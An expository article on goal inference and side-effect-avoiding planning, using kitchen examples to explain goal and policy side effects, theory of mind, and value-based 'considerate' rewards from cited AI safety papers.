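# How a planner can tell when its actions frustrate other agents: theory of mind and goal inference

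## Why a planner needs to know what others want

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out in advance which actions lead to a goal. The planner may be a person, a robot or a program, and it usually shares its surroundings with others who have their own goals. Even if it succeeds at its own task, it can frustrate others by leaving them less able to get what they want than they would otherwise have been. To notice this, the planner needs some idea of what they want. Estimating this from what they do or say is called goal inference, which is part of theory of mind, the broader ability to reason about others' beliefs, goals and intentions.

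Ruth and Tom share a kitchen. On Sunday afternoon Ruth cooks, eats and goes out, leaving the fridge door open. When Tom comes home, his chicken has gone off and the shops have shut, so he cannot cook. Ruth achieved her goal of "dinner made", and nothing in that goal ruled out leaving the fridge open.

### What a stated goal leaves open

Many plans would have ended with Ruth's dinner made. They differ in whether she shuts the fridge, uses the last of the milk or washes the pan, and her goal does not rank them. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change a plan causes that is not explicitly part of the goal. The paper gives the example of roommates who each cook alone, knowing that one of them will need the kitchen next, and try to do as little harm as possible to whoever that is. The cook does not negotiate with the next person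 or count on their cooperation. Ruth only has to pick, among the plans that give her dinner, one that leaves Tom able to make his.

Here that means she has to push a door. Sometimes the consequences are worse. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes one where a box stands between the agent and its target. The designers want the agent to take a longer path and push the box to the right, where the agent can still move it back, instead of pushing it down, which can't be undone.

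A designer who expanded the goal from making dinner to making dinner and shutting the fridge would still have to account for the milk, the pan and the hob. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They wrote that the designer really means "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment" (quoted in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*), but nobody has written those constraints down. According to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), side effects often do damage without stopping the agent from finishing its task, and designers find these hard to foresee. Ruth's dinner, for example, was fine even though the fridge was left open.

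Another repair is to change as little as possible, which Klassen and colleagues describe as the conservative stance for a planner that lacks better information. Ruth could follow this rule without knowing anything about Tom, and would have shut the fridge. But the rule also treats cleaning Tom's dirty pan as a change to avoid. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent that loses reward for every departure from the starting state will also resist changes that other agents make. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) take up another remark by Amodei and colleagues: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

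A planner that protects its own future options can still take away other agents' options. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents cannot. Likewise, a robot that keeps the screwdriver when it finishes its work helps itself but harms whoever needs the screwdriver next. Whether the change is bad depends on who else is around and what they are trying to do, and a planner cannot infer that from its own goal or abilities.

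### The vocabulary of planning

A **state** describes the world at one moment using the features the planner tracks, such as whether the fridge is open, the chicken is fresh, or the pan is clean. If the description leaves out the fridge door, a planner that works from it cannot notice that the door is open. Klassen and colleagues say that people who build planning problems by hand often leave out the symbols needed to express side effects, and they count the need for a rich enough description among the limits of their own method.

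An **action** turns one state into another if its preconditions hold. Frying requires a clean pan and fresh chicken, and afterwards the chicken is cooked and the pan is dirty.

A **goal** is a set of states that the agent would accept. Ruth's goal contains every state in which her dinner is made, including those with the fridge open.

A **plan** is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal state. If $s_0$ is the present state, $S_G$ is the set of goal states, and $\delta(s_0,\pi)$ is the state that a sequence $\pi$ leads to from $s_0$, then $\pi$ is a plan when $\delta(s_0,\pi)\in S_G$. Tom's plan might be to fetch chicken, fry it and eat it.

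A **policy** is a rule that gives an action for each state it covers. Tom's policy is to wash the pan if it is dirty and fry if it is clean, so it still works when he finds a dirty pan. His fixed plan fails in that case because it has no step for washing.

Goals of this kind are either met or not met. A **reward** is a number the agent receives for a step, so outcomes can be better or worse by degrees. Tom might get 10 for eating dinner and lose 1 for scrubbing a pan.

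Outcomes can also be uncertain. The hob, for example, may light nine times in ten. The usual model for acting under uncertainty is the **Markov decision process**, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so how the pan got dirty doesn't affect whether Tom can fry in it.

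The **value function** adds all this up. For an agent that follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$, it gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right]$$

Suppose Tom gets a reward of 10 when he eats and 0 for every other step, with $\gamma=0.9$. In a clean kitchen he needs three actions, so the kitchen is worth $0.9^2\times 10=8.1$ to him. A dirty pan adds a fourth action and lowers the value to 7.29. If the chicken has spoiled and the shops are shut, the value is 0. Ruth's leaving the fridge open therefore lowers the value by 8.1, ten times the 0.81 lost to a dirty pan. These values depend on Tom's policy, so if he burns most of what he cooks, even a clean kitchen has a low value for him, through no fault of Ruth's.

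Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use other agents' value functions in this way, as a stand-in for their welfare and their continued ability to act. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), a later paper by the same group, gives another kitchen example, in which a robot chef in a university dorm should clean up after cooking, leave some milk if others may need it, and keep allergens away from students who react to them. In both works the robot starts with a list of possible value functions and a probability for each. This is a large assumption, because the robot is given what others might want in advance and the method has no step for learning it by watching them.

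### Theory of mind

People can infer what others want by watching them. The name for this ability, "theory of mind", goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody observes mental states directly, and because people can predict behaviour by assuming them.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of an actor who could not get at some bananas, for instance because they hung too high. The trainer froze the tape near its end, gave her two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room while she chose. She picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem. Later tapes showed an actor struggling to get out of a locked cage, or shivering beside a heater that had gone out. For these, Sarah had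 to choose between, for example, an intact key, a twisted one and a broken one, and she made one mistake in twelve choices. The tapes resemble Tom's situation because each shows someone who cannot get what he wants, and the right photograph shows what would help.

It is unclear how much this proves. Sarah may simply have completed familiar sequences, such as a key going with a lock, or she may have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there. Premack and Woodruff had some evidence against the second explanation. When the actor was her favourite trainer, she chose the photograph of a good outcome eight times out of eight. For a man she showed no affection for, she chose it only two times out of eight and otherwise picked a bad outcome, such as a fall over the box. They admitted that their first experiment could not decide between the explanations. Tomasello (2022),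 in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, objects more bluntly that this was one language-trained ape, who might have relied on an association between doors and keys.

Tomasello puts more weight on a later experiment by Call and colleagues, in which a person who had been passing food to a chimpanzee stopped. In some trials he was unwilling and teased the ape with the food, and in others he was unable because he kept dropping it or could not force it through a small hole. The experimenters matched the movements of the food and of the person's gaze fairly closely across the two kinds of trial. The chimpanzees grew frustrated with the unwilling person but stayed patient with the unable one, which is hard to explain unless they understood what he was trying to do. Tomasello concludes that great apes understand goals, but leaves open whether they understand beliefs.

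Computer scientists came to the problem from different starting points. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces it to the beginnings of game theory and a 1951 procedure called fictitious play, in which each player models the other's strategy by counting how often the other has made each move. Work on recognising goals and plans was under way by 1978, the year of Sarah's videotapes, and dialogue systems later used it to work out what their users wanted. Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent broadly, as something that takes in part of the history of the interaction and predicts the agent's next actions, its general style of play, or its current goals and plans. Fictitious play fits this definition even though it does not model goals.

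### Predicting a movement and knowing its purpose

How a planner predicts what others will do matters a great deal if it wants to avoid frustrating them. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) give the example of Harold, who usually buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk to the north lot without thinking about his mind, because she only needs to have noticed that he goes wherever he last saw the truck.

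In one version of this story, the truck stays in the north lot all day. In another, Grace sends it home at eleven. Harold doesn't hear that it has left, so he takes the same walk at the same hour in both versions. A program that forecasts his path makes the same correct forecast in both. Only an observer who knows that he is walking to get lunch can tell that Grace has kept him from getting his Lebanese food by sending the truck away.

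Forecasting that Harold will turn round and walk back would not show whether he was frustrated, because he also walks back after buying lunch. Past data on Harold may also not cover a new situation. Ho and colleagues observe that Grace might know from experience how he reacts to an empty lot, but not how he reacts to finding a gorilla in it. Cuzzolin (2026) argues more generally, in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, that trajectory prediction cannot explain why someone acts as they do, and considers this the main reason to give machines a theory of mind.

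A planner also needs to know what others want because it has to compare actions it has not yet taken. Suppose Harold uses the south door only when he is going to the truck in the south lot. His use of the door then predicts where he will eat, but Grace can't get him to eat in the south lot by urging him through that door while he believes the truck is in the north. He would go out and turn north again. To choose well, she needs a causal model of how his beliefs and his desire for lunch determine where he walks. Ho and colleagues accept that habit and statistical prediction are enough for much of daily life. In the kitchen, for example, the rule "Always shut the fridge" protects Tom without anyone having to think about him. But such a rule doesn't help in a new situation, such as when Tom has put the chicken on the counter to thaw and Ruth tidies it away.

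### The three parts of the judgment

To judge her plan, Ruth has to estimate what Tom wants, what he could have achieved otherwise, and what he can achieve in the kitchen as she leaves it. She has frustrated him if her plan leaves him with less of what he wants than he would otherwise have had. The exact tests, including the one for a goal that has become unreachable, need more careful definitions, but they all use these estimates. A mistake in any of them can give her the wrong answer.

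Suppose a cook thinks Tom wants chicken when he wants an omelette. She saves the chicken, uses up the eggs and believes she has done him no harm. Klassen and colleagues see a similar danger in their own method. A robot that works to keep the goals on its list achievable may disrupt the environment further and make unlisted goals unachievable.

Or she may know exactly what Tom wants but be wrong about what he could have had. If the gas supply failed that morning, he could not have cooked dinner no matter what she did, so it would be a mistake to blame the open fridge. Conversely, if she wrongly believes the chicken had gone off before she opened the fridge, she will excuse a plan that deprived him of his meal.

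Finally, she may misjudge what Tom can do in the kitchen after she leaves. Say she shuts the fridge, washes the only pan and puts it away on the top shelf. She knows that Tom wants to cook and that he could have cooked that morning. But she judges the shelf's height by her own reach and doesn't realize that Tom, who is shorter, can't get the pan down.

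## What counts as frustrating another agent

If there is a stool in the kitchen, Tom can get the pan down from the top shelf and eat a few minutes late; otherwise, he goes without dinner. Ruth has frustrated him either way, but missing dinner is worse than fetching a stool, so a planner that cannot avoid both outcomes needs to know which one it is choosing.

### Blocking a goal, spoiling a plan, setting someone back

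Ruth **blocks a goal** if Tom could have reached it and she makes it unreachable, for example if she lets the chicken go off and the shops have shut. She **spoils a plan** if she makes Tom's current plan or policy fail, even if he can still reach his goal another way. She **sets him back** if she makes his goal take more time or effort, or makes him less likely to reach it, without blocking it.

Suppose Tom plans to grill his chicken and Ruth breaks the grill. He can still fry the chicken, so she has spoiled his plan without blocking his goal. If frying takes no longer and he likes the result just as much, she hasn't set him back either, apart from making him replan. Now suppose he plans to fry the chicken and she leaves the pan dirty. His policy already includes washing a dirty pan, so his plan still works, but she has set him back because he eats one step later.

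In their 2021 paper *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith give two reasons to count a spoiled plan even when the goal is still within reach. The other agent has to put effort into making a new plan, and it may not know that it needs one. If nobody tells Tom about the grill, he puts his chicken under it and comes back later to find the chicken still raw.

### Failing to help

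Tom's breakfast pan is still dirty when Ruth starts cooking. She uses her own pan, washes it and leaves his in the sink. She has failed to help Tom, but she hasn't frustrated him, because he is as able to cook as if she had never come in. She could also help and frustrate him at the same time, by washing his pan but leaving the fridge open so that his chicken spoils.

A planner can easily confuse frustrating other agents with failing to help them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for whatever others can expect to achieve has a reason to help them as well as to leave them alone. They therefore offer a version that caps this reward at what the others could expect to achieve at the start. With the cap, Ruth loses reward if she ruins the chicken but gains none if she washes the pan. They admit that such an agent might still do best by causing some damage and then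 doing just enough good to make up for it.

Castelfranchi (1997), in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, similarly separates interference from help. He first defines interference and dependence between individual agents acting in a common world, then introduces help through goal adoption, which he treats as a basic ingredient of exchange and cooperation. Ruth has to adopt Tom's goal to help him, but to avoid interfering she only has to choose among the plans that already serve her own. Interference doesn't require ill will either. Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis note in *Beyond Goal-Rationality* that systems pursuing their own goals in a shared environment can get in each other's way without anyone having anticipated it. Frustrating someone on purpose is a separate matter, covered later under hindering.

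### Harm

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg works from the standard account in jurisprudence, on which someone harms a person by thwarting one of that person's interests. A person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Feinberg divides interests into two groups. Welfare interests are in things a person needs whatever their aims, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are in long-range aims that the person values at least partly as ends in themselves, such as writing a book or raising a family.

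On this account, Ruth can frustrate Tom without harming him. Suppose Tom suddenly wants a biscuit and Ruth has just eaten the last one. She has made his goal unreachable for the evening, but a passing desire, such as Feinberg's example of wanting to go to the cinema, doesn't create an interest. Even a strong desire may not create one. Feinberg observes that football fans who haven't bet on the match may long for their team to win and still have no stake in it.

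Ruth can also harm Tom without frustrating any of his goals. Feinberg holds that people have an interest in their health even if they do not want to be healthy. Suppose Tom doesn't care about his lungs, and Ruth's cooking fills the kitchen with fumes every evening. He gets all the dinners he wants, but the fumes damage his health. A planner that considers only Tom's goals would not detect this harm.

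One reason to define harm more narrowly than frustration is that many liberals accept that preventing harm to others can justify coercion. If every unwelcome effect counted as harm, that principle would justify interfering with almost anything people do. The philosophers Shaw and Tanyi argue that the principle therefore needs a firm line between harming others and merely affecting them for the worse. A planner deciding where to put a pan isn't coercing anyone, so it can consider smaller effects too.

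### The emotion

Tom may also *feel* frustrated even though Ruth hasn't hindered his plan. For example, he comes home, sees the fridge open and swears, but the chicken is still cold and he cooks it as planned.

Conversely, someone's goal can be blocked without their feeling frustrated, if they never find out. Suppose Tom leaves a jar of jam for his sister, and Ruth eats it. His sister doesn't know about the jam and Tom never asks, so he goes on believing that she had it. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* contrasts two views of such cases. A classical utilitarian, who cares about experiences, holds that leaving a person's desire unfulfilled doesn't harm them if they will never know. The philosopher R. M. Hare, who cares about preferences, disagrees.

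A planner has a practical reason to set the emotion aside. Ruth could keep Tom from feeling frustrated by replacing the jam before he notices. Lying to him about it would work just as well, so a planner that tried to minimise the feeling would have no reason to prefer replacing the jam.

### Definitions a planner can use

Klassen and colleagues precisely define blocking a goal and spoiling a plan. They assume that the outcome of each action is certain, and that the acting agent carries out its whole plan before some other agent has a turn.

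Let $A_i$ be the set of actions that agent $i$ can take, and let $\hat S_G$ be the set of states that satisfy some goal. As before, $\delta(s,\hat\pi)$ is the state that the sequence of actions $\hat\pi$ leads to from state $s$. The goal is **achievable** by agent $i$ in state $s$ if

$$\text{there is a sequence }\hat\pi\text{ of actions from }A_i\text{ such that }\delta(s,\hat\pi)\in\hat S_G.$$

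A goal is achievable for Tom only if he can bring it about by his own actions, so if only Ruth can reach the pan, frying is not achievable for him.

The acting agent's plan $\pi$ has a **goal side effect** on agent $i$ if $i$ could achieve its goal from the starting state $s_0$ but cannot achieve it from $\delta(s_0,\pi)$, the state after the plan runs. This formalizes blocking a goal. The starting state is the baseline here, and the next section covers other baselines.

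A **policy side effect** formalizes the idea of spoiling another agent's plan. Suppose agent $i$ follows a policy $\rho$ that would have reached the goal from $s_0$. The acting agent's plan $\pi$ has a policy side effect if $\rho$ no longer reaches the goal from $\delta(s_0,\pi)$, the state after $\pi$ is carried out.

In their 2021 version, Klassen and McIlraith tested whether the other agent's exact sequence of actions would still work. That test is too strict. Suppose Tom plans to take the pan off its hook, fry the chicken and eat it, and Ruth puts the pan on the hob for him. Tom can no longer take the pan off the hook, so his sequence fails at the first step and the test counts Ruth's help as frustrating his plan. The later version turns his sequence into a policy. In each state, the policy picks the latest step from which the rest of the plan still leads to the goal, so it skips whatever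 is already done. Here it starts with frying the chicken, and Tom's plan still works.

Every blocked goal implies a spoiled plan. The goal was achievable at the start, so at least one plan would have worked. If no sequence of the agent's own actions can now reach the goal, no policy can either, because following a policy produces such a sequence. The plan that would have worked therefore no longer does. A spoiled plan doesn't always mean a blocked goal, as the broken grill shows, because another plan may still work.

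But the plan Ruth spoils need not be the one Tom had in mind. Suppose Tom intends to fry his chicken on a gas stove, not knowing that the gas is off, when he could roast it in the electric oven. If Ruth lets the chicken go bad, she blocks his goal and spoils a plan he could have made. She doesn't spoil his actual plan, because it was going to fail anyway. A planner that checked only the plans other agents hold would therefore miss some blocked goals.

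Often the acting agent can't spare everyone, so it needs a way to compare plans. Klassen and colleagues give it a list $H$ of pairs, each made up of a goal and an agent that can achieve it at the start, and a weight $w$ for each pair. The score of a plan is the total weight of the goals it blocks:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\sum_{(\hat S_G,\,i)\in H} w(\hat S_G,i)\cdot I\big(\hat S_G\text{ is not achievable by }i\text{ in }\delta(s_0,\pi)\big)$$

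Here $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A plan is **goal-preserving** if no other plan that achieves the acting agent's goal has a lower score. The score for spoiled plans is defined the same way, with policies in place of agents, and a plan with the lowest such score is **policy-preserving**. The section on uncertain goals covers where the weights come from.

### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

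Klassen and colleagues illustrate the scores with a small grid world. A robot truck has to reach a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. These three possible goals make up the list, each with a weight of 1.

If the truck drives straight to the factory, its oil cuts off the tree, the wood and the fountain. This blocks all three goals, for a score of 3 out of 3. The truck can also clean up to three cells after driving over them. In one plan, it cleans cells so that the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain. Only the wood is out of reach, so the score falls to 1. The same plan spoils two of the three routes the animals had planned, because the raccoon also has to take a different route. Klassen and McIlraith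 worked out that the truck must block at least one goal if it can clean only three cells, and that keeping all three goals within reach would require cleaning four.

In their earlier version, the truck can also use the three cells to clean a path that leaves the beaver both the tree and the wood but leaves the raccoon without its fountain, and so with nothing. This blocks one goal, as the truck's other plan does, but it spoils fewer plans because it spoils only the raccoon's. A planner that minimised spoiled plans would therefore choose it. The scores add up entries on a list, so with equal weights, two losses to one animal count the same as one loss to each of two animals.

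### Turning the score into a planning problem

Finding a goal-preserving plan looks harder than ordinary planning. In the wildlife example, for every plan the truck might follow, the planner has to work out what the beaver and the raccoon could do afterwards, which is itself a planning problem. Klassen and colleagues instead combine all of these problems into one larger problem that a standard optimal planner can solve.

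1. The planner picks actions for the truck until the truck reaches the factory. These cost nothing.
2. A special action copies every fact about the grid, including where the oil is, and ends the truck's turn.
3. The planner takes an entry from the list, restores the grid from the copy and gives the animal its turn. The animal's moves cost nothing either.
4. If the animal reaches its goal, the planner ticks off the entry for free. It can also mark the entry as a failure, but then it pays the entry's weight.
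5. The planner repeats the last two steps until it has dealt with every entry.

Under the cleaning plan that spares the tree and the fountain, the beaver walks to the tree, so the planner adds no penalty. The planner then restores the grid and finds no clean route to the wood, so it adds a penalty of 1. It restores the grid again, and the raccoon walks around to the fountain, which adds no penalty. The total penalty is 1, compared with 3 for the straight route, so the planner prefers to clean. It then keeps only the truck's part of the plan, because the animals' moves were included only to test what they could do.

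This works because the planner also chooses the animals' moves and minimizes the total cost. It finds a way to the tree if one exists, and accepts the added cost only if none does. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the lowest cost of a complete plan equals the lowest score of a plan for the truck. The truck's part of any complete plan has a score no higher than the whole plan's cost, and any plan for the truck can be extended into a complete plan whose cost is no higher than the truck plan's score.

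Checking for spoiled plans is simpler, because the planner already has the other agent's plan and can work backwards from the goal. To eat, Tom needs cooked chicken. To fry the chicken and then eat it, he needs fresh chicken and a clean pan on the hob. To start by taking the pan down, he needs fresh chicken and a clean pan on its hook. Once Ruth has finished, the planner checks whether everything on at least one of these lists is true. If it is, Tom can still carry out his plan from that step.

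### What happened on twelve problems

Klassen and colleagues tried this on the wildlife world and on adapted versions of three standard test worlds for planners, where hoists store crates, aircraft carry passengers and robots paint floor tiles. Each hoist, aircraft or robot was a separate agent. They picked these worlds because the agents in them can seriously get in each other's way. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept, and note in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that they wrote the lists of possible goals by hand.

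There were twelve problems. On each one they compared an ordinary plan with one that changed as few facts as possible, one that spoiled as few plans as possible and one that blocked as few goals as possible. The ordinary plan blocked a goal in five of the twelve. That overstates the variety, because two of the five were copies of a third, padded with extra objects that nobody needed. Without the copies, ten problems remain, with 27 goals and 52 plans on their lists. The totals are:

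| What the planner minimised | Goals blocked (of 27) | Plans spoiled (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 6 | 40 |
| Changed facts | 4 | 33 |
| Spoiled plans | not reported | 11 |
| Blocked goals | 1 | not reported |

The one blocked goal in the last row comes from the wildlife world, where the truck runs out of cleaning. The ordinary plan spoiled at least one other plan in every problem. Planning that took spoiled plans into account spoiled none in five of the ten problems, but did no better than the ordinary plan in two. The possible improvement depends on how closely the agents' tasks are connected, and Klassen and colleagues are wary of drawing general conclusions from the counts.

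An ordinary plan took about half a second. Avoiding side effects of any kind took at least ten times as long, and avoiding blocked goals took between 15 and 102 seconds, including the time to translate the problem. Part of that difference may come from the software, since the goal-preserving runs needed a different planner from the others. Extra objects also slowed translation, even when they made no difference to the task. In the padded copies of one crate problem, doubling and then tripling the objects raised the translation time for blocked goals from 0.9 seconds to 10.1 and then 48.5. The program writes out every action for every combination of objects before it starts, and the researchers think a smarter translation could avoid some of this.

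A plan that changes as little as possible can still frustrate another agent. In the floor-painting problem floortile-a, the ordinary plan changed six facts that the goal didn't mention and blocked no goals. The plan that changed the fewest facts changed only two, but it blocked a goal. Counting changes treats every fact as equally important, but other agents depend on some facts much more than others. Robots in this world can't stand on a painted tile, so painting a single tile in a narrow place can shut another robot out. Parking a robot in a different corner also counts as a change, but it may not block any other robot.

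The result was similar in the wildlife world, where changing as little as possible reduced the number of changed facts from 17 to 13 but left all three animal goals out of reach. The rule did save the one blocked goal in another floor-painting problem and both blocked goals in a crate problem. But it helps other agents only by luck, because the count of changed facts doesn't take them into account.

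### Hard cases for the definition

When Ruth cracks an egg, she blocks every goal that needs that egg whole, such as painting it for Easter. Blocking any goal that Tom could have reached counts as a goal side effect, whether or not he wanted to reach it. Nearly every plan blocks some goal, so the result depends on which goals are included and how much weight each one gets.

Klassen and colleagues give two reasons for putting a goal on the list, and the reasons conflict when Tom could pursue a goal but never will. If a goal's weight is the probability that he will pursue it next, Ruth can throw out the only cake tin without penalty, because Tom never bakes. If the weight is how important it is to leave him the choice, losing the tin counts even if he never touches it. In the sense of "frustrate" used here, she hasn't frustrated him, because he doesn't want a cake, but she has removed an option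 and may frustrate him later if he changes his mind. Valuing his freedom to choose can't mean giving every conceivable goal equal weight, because a hundred ways of playing with an egg would then outweigh making dinner.

Some goals deserve to be blocked. When a gardener's fence keeps a deer from her lettuces, it frustrates the deer's goal, and most people would say she was right to put it up. The formula still treats this as a goal side effect, and with a weight of 1 it counts as much as shutting a neighbour out of his house. *Harm to Others* (Feinberg, 1984) relates setting back an interest to wrongdoing and to the violation of rights, but the formula represents neither. Whoever sets the weights has to judge whether blocking a goal is wrong or violates a right.

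The natural choice is to give "eat the lettuces" a weight of 0 and keep the deer's other goals on the list. A planner with those weights will put the fence round the vegetable bed and leave the way to the stream open. The definition also allows negative weights for goals that deserve blocking, but these break the translation into a planning problem. The planner can mark any entry as a failure, whether or not the deer could have succeeded, so it would collect the reward for blocking the lettuce goal without putting up a fence.

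Another difficulty is that the definition requires agents to reach their goals by their own actions. Tom's cat cannot open a tin. If Ruth loses the tin opener, the cat goes hungry, but she has not blocked the cat's goal, since the cat could never have reached it alone. Her act counts only if "the cat has eaten" is also listed as one of Tom's goals. Feinberg describes this kind of relationship from the dependent's side. If one person depends wholly on another's help, the helper's good fortune is one of the dependent person's welfare interests. Castelfranchi's decision to define dependence alongside interference makes sense because this definition overlooks the agents that rely most on others.

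The definition can also overlook effects on Tom's mind. If Ruth falsely tells him that the shops are shut, his goal remains achievable because he could still walk there and buy a chicken, but he won't go. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, lists six ways an adversary could reduce another agent's agency. Two act on the outside world, making the agent's actions fail or leaving it only bad options. The other four affect its planning, its desires, its belief that its desires are achievable, and its ability to form true beliefs. Swarup adds that all six can happen unintentionally. To recognize that Ruth's lie frustrates Tom, a planner would need to include his beliefs in its description of the state.

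Finally, the definition covers only the next goal. Suppose there are four eggs and the shops are shut until Wednesday. Tom wants an omelette on Monday and pancakes on Tuesday, and each takes two eggs. If Ruth uses two eggs, Tom can still make either dish but not both. Her score is 0 because each goal is still achievable on its own. The algorithm misses the conflict because it puts the eggs back after testing the omelette and before testing the pancakes. The same thing happens if the pancakes are for a third roommate, who could have them only if Tom went without his omelette. A planner could list "omelette and pancakes" as a single goal for Tom, but only if someone thought of that combination in advance.

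What happens before the plan ends also doesn't matter under these definitions. Klassen and McIlraith describe a shopper who leaves the front door open during the whole trip and locks it after coming home. The final state is fine, although anyone could have walked in. They suggest measuring how much the world differs from its starting state after every step and adding up the results, so that a door left open for an hour is penalized more than one left open for a minute, but leave the computation to later work.

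## How much worse off, and compared with what

When Tom has to fetch a stool to reach the pan, Ruth's score for blocked goals stays at 0, however long that takes. To count this delay, a planner needs to measure how much each agent loses. It can use a value function, which falls when an agent will take longer to reach its goal or is less likely to reach it, as well as when the goal becomes unreachable.

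### Adding other agents' prospects to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues build this measure into the reward of a learning agent. The agent collects its usual reward $r_1$ at each step. When it finishes its task, it also receives a payment that depends on how well others can expect to do in the state $s'$ it leaves behind:

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the task goes on}\\[2pt] \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(\mathcal V,P,s') & \text{if the task ends in } s'\end{cases}$$

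Here $\mathcal V$ is a list of possible value functions for whoever comes next, $P$ gives the probability of each, and $F$ combines them into one number. The value functions may belong to different people, or they may be different guesses about one person. The two **caring coefficients**, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to the others' prospects, respectively. Ruth considers only her own dinner if $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$, and gives it no weight if $\alpha_1=0$.

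Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer three choices of $F$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average:}\quad & \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')\\
\text{worst case:}\quad & \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')\\
\text{capped average:}\quad & \sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The last of these is the capped version described earlier, with the value of the starting state $s_0$ as the cap.

Suppose that either Tom or a third roommate, Ana, will use the kitchen next, with equal probability. As it stands, the kitchen is worth 8 to Tom and 4 to Ana. Ruth is putting things away and could leave the cupboards as they are or rearrange them in one of three ways.

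| What Ruth does | Tom | Ana | Average | Worst case | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cupboards alone | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Moves the good pans to Ana's side | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Splits the pans evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Puts Ana's things within her reach | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7 | 6 |

Moving the good pans gives the same average as leaving everything alone, because Ana's gain of 5 cancels Tom's loss of 5. The capped average falls to 3.5 because it counts Tom's loss but not Ana's gain. But it gives Ruth no reason to put Ana's things within reach, which would help Ana without making Tom worse off.

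The worst-case score is higher for splitting the pans than for leaving them, although splitting takes 3 from Tom to give Ana 1. The score also depends only on the lowest number, so if Ana's value were stuck at −50 whatever Ruth did, Ruth could ruin Tom's dinner without changing it. The lowest number can come from any value function with a probability above zero, even one that Ruth considers almost impossible.

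The cap can also fail to protect individuals, because Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow one entry on the list to combine the values of several agents. Within such an entry, one agent's gain can offset another's loss before the cap applies, so each agent needs their own entry to be protected.

Because this reward or penalty comes at the end, an agent may also have a reason never to finish. If Tom loses reward with every step, his value is negative, and Ruth could avoid the penalty by staying in the kitchen forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the average function rules out such endless delay under three conditions: the agent does not discount later rewards, it loses reward with each of its own steps, and it has some way to finish. It would then lose more by delaying forever than from any penalty. They list the problem in other cases as a limitation of their method.

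### Salad, salt and a shared key

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the average function in a simulated kitchen, with both caring coefficients set to 1 and a penalty of 1 for each action. They compared the resulting agent with one that considers only its own task and one that imagines doing the next agent's task itself. The latter is based on *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), in which an agent receives a reward for staying able to complete tasks it might be given later.

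In the table, the first number in each pair is how many extra steps the acting agent took, and the second is how many extra steps the next agent needed. "Never" means the next agent could not complete its task.

| What the acting agent considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task only | 0, never | 0, never | 0, never | 0, 0 |
| Itself doing the next task | 1, 0 | 1, never | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
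| The next agent's own values | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

Salad repeats the example of Ruth's fridge, where one extra step closes the door and saves the remaining ingredients. Both agents have the same abilities, so imagining oneself in the other's place works well. In Peanut, the next agent has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. An agent without the allergy that imagines itself in the other's place only wipes the kitchen down, which takes one. In Salt, the acting agent is tall and puts the salt back on the top shelf, so the shorter agent loses a step getting it down. In Cookies, the acting agent spends one step turning on an oven it does not need, which saves the next agent two. The average function rewards this extra step, but a cap at the starting value would not.

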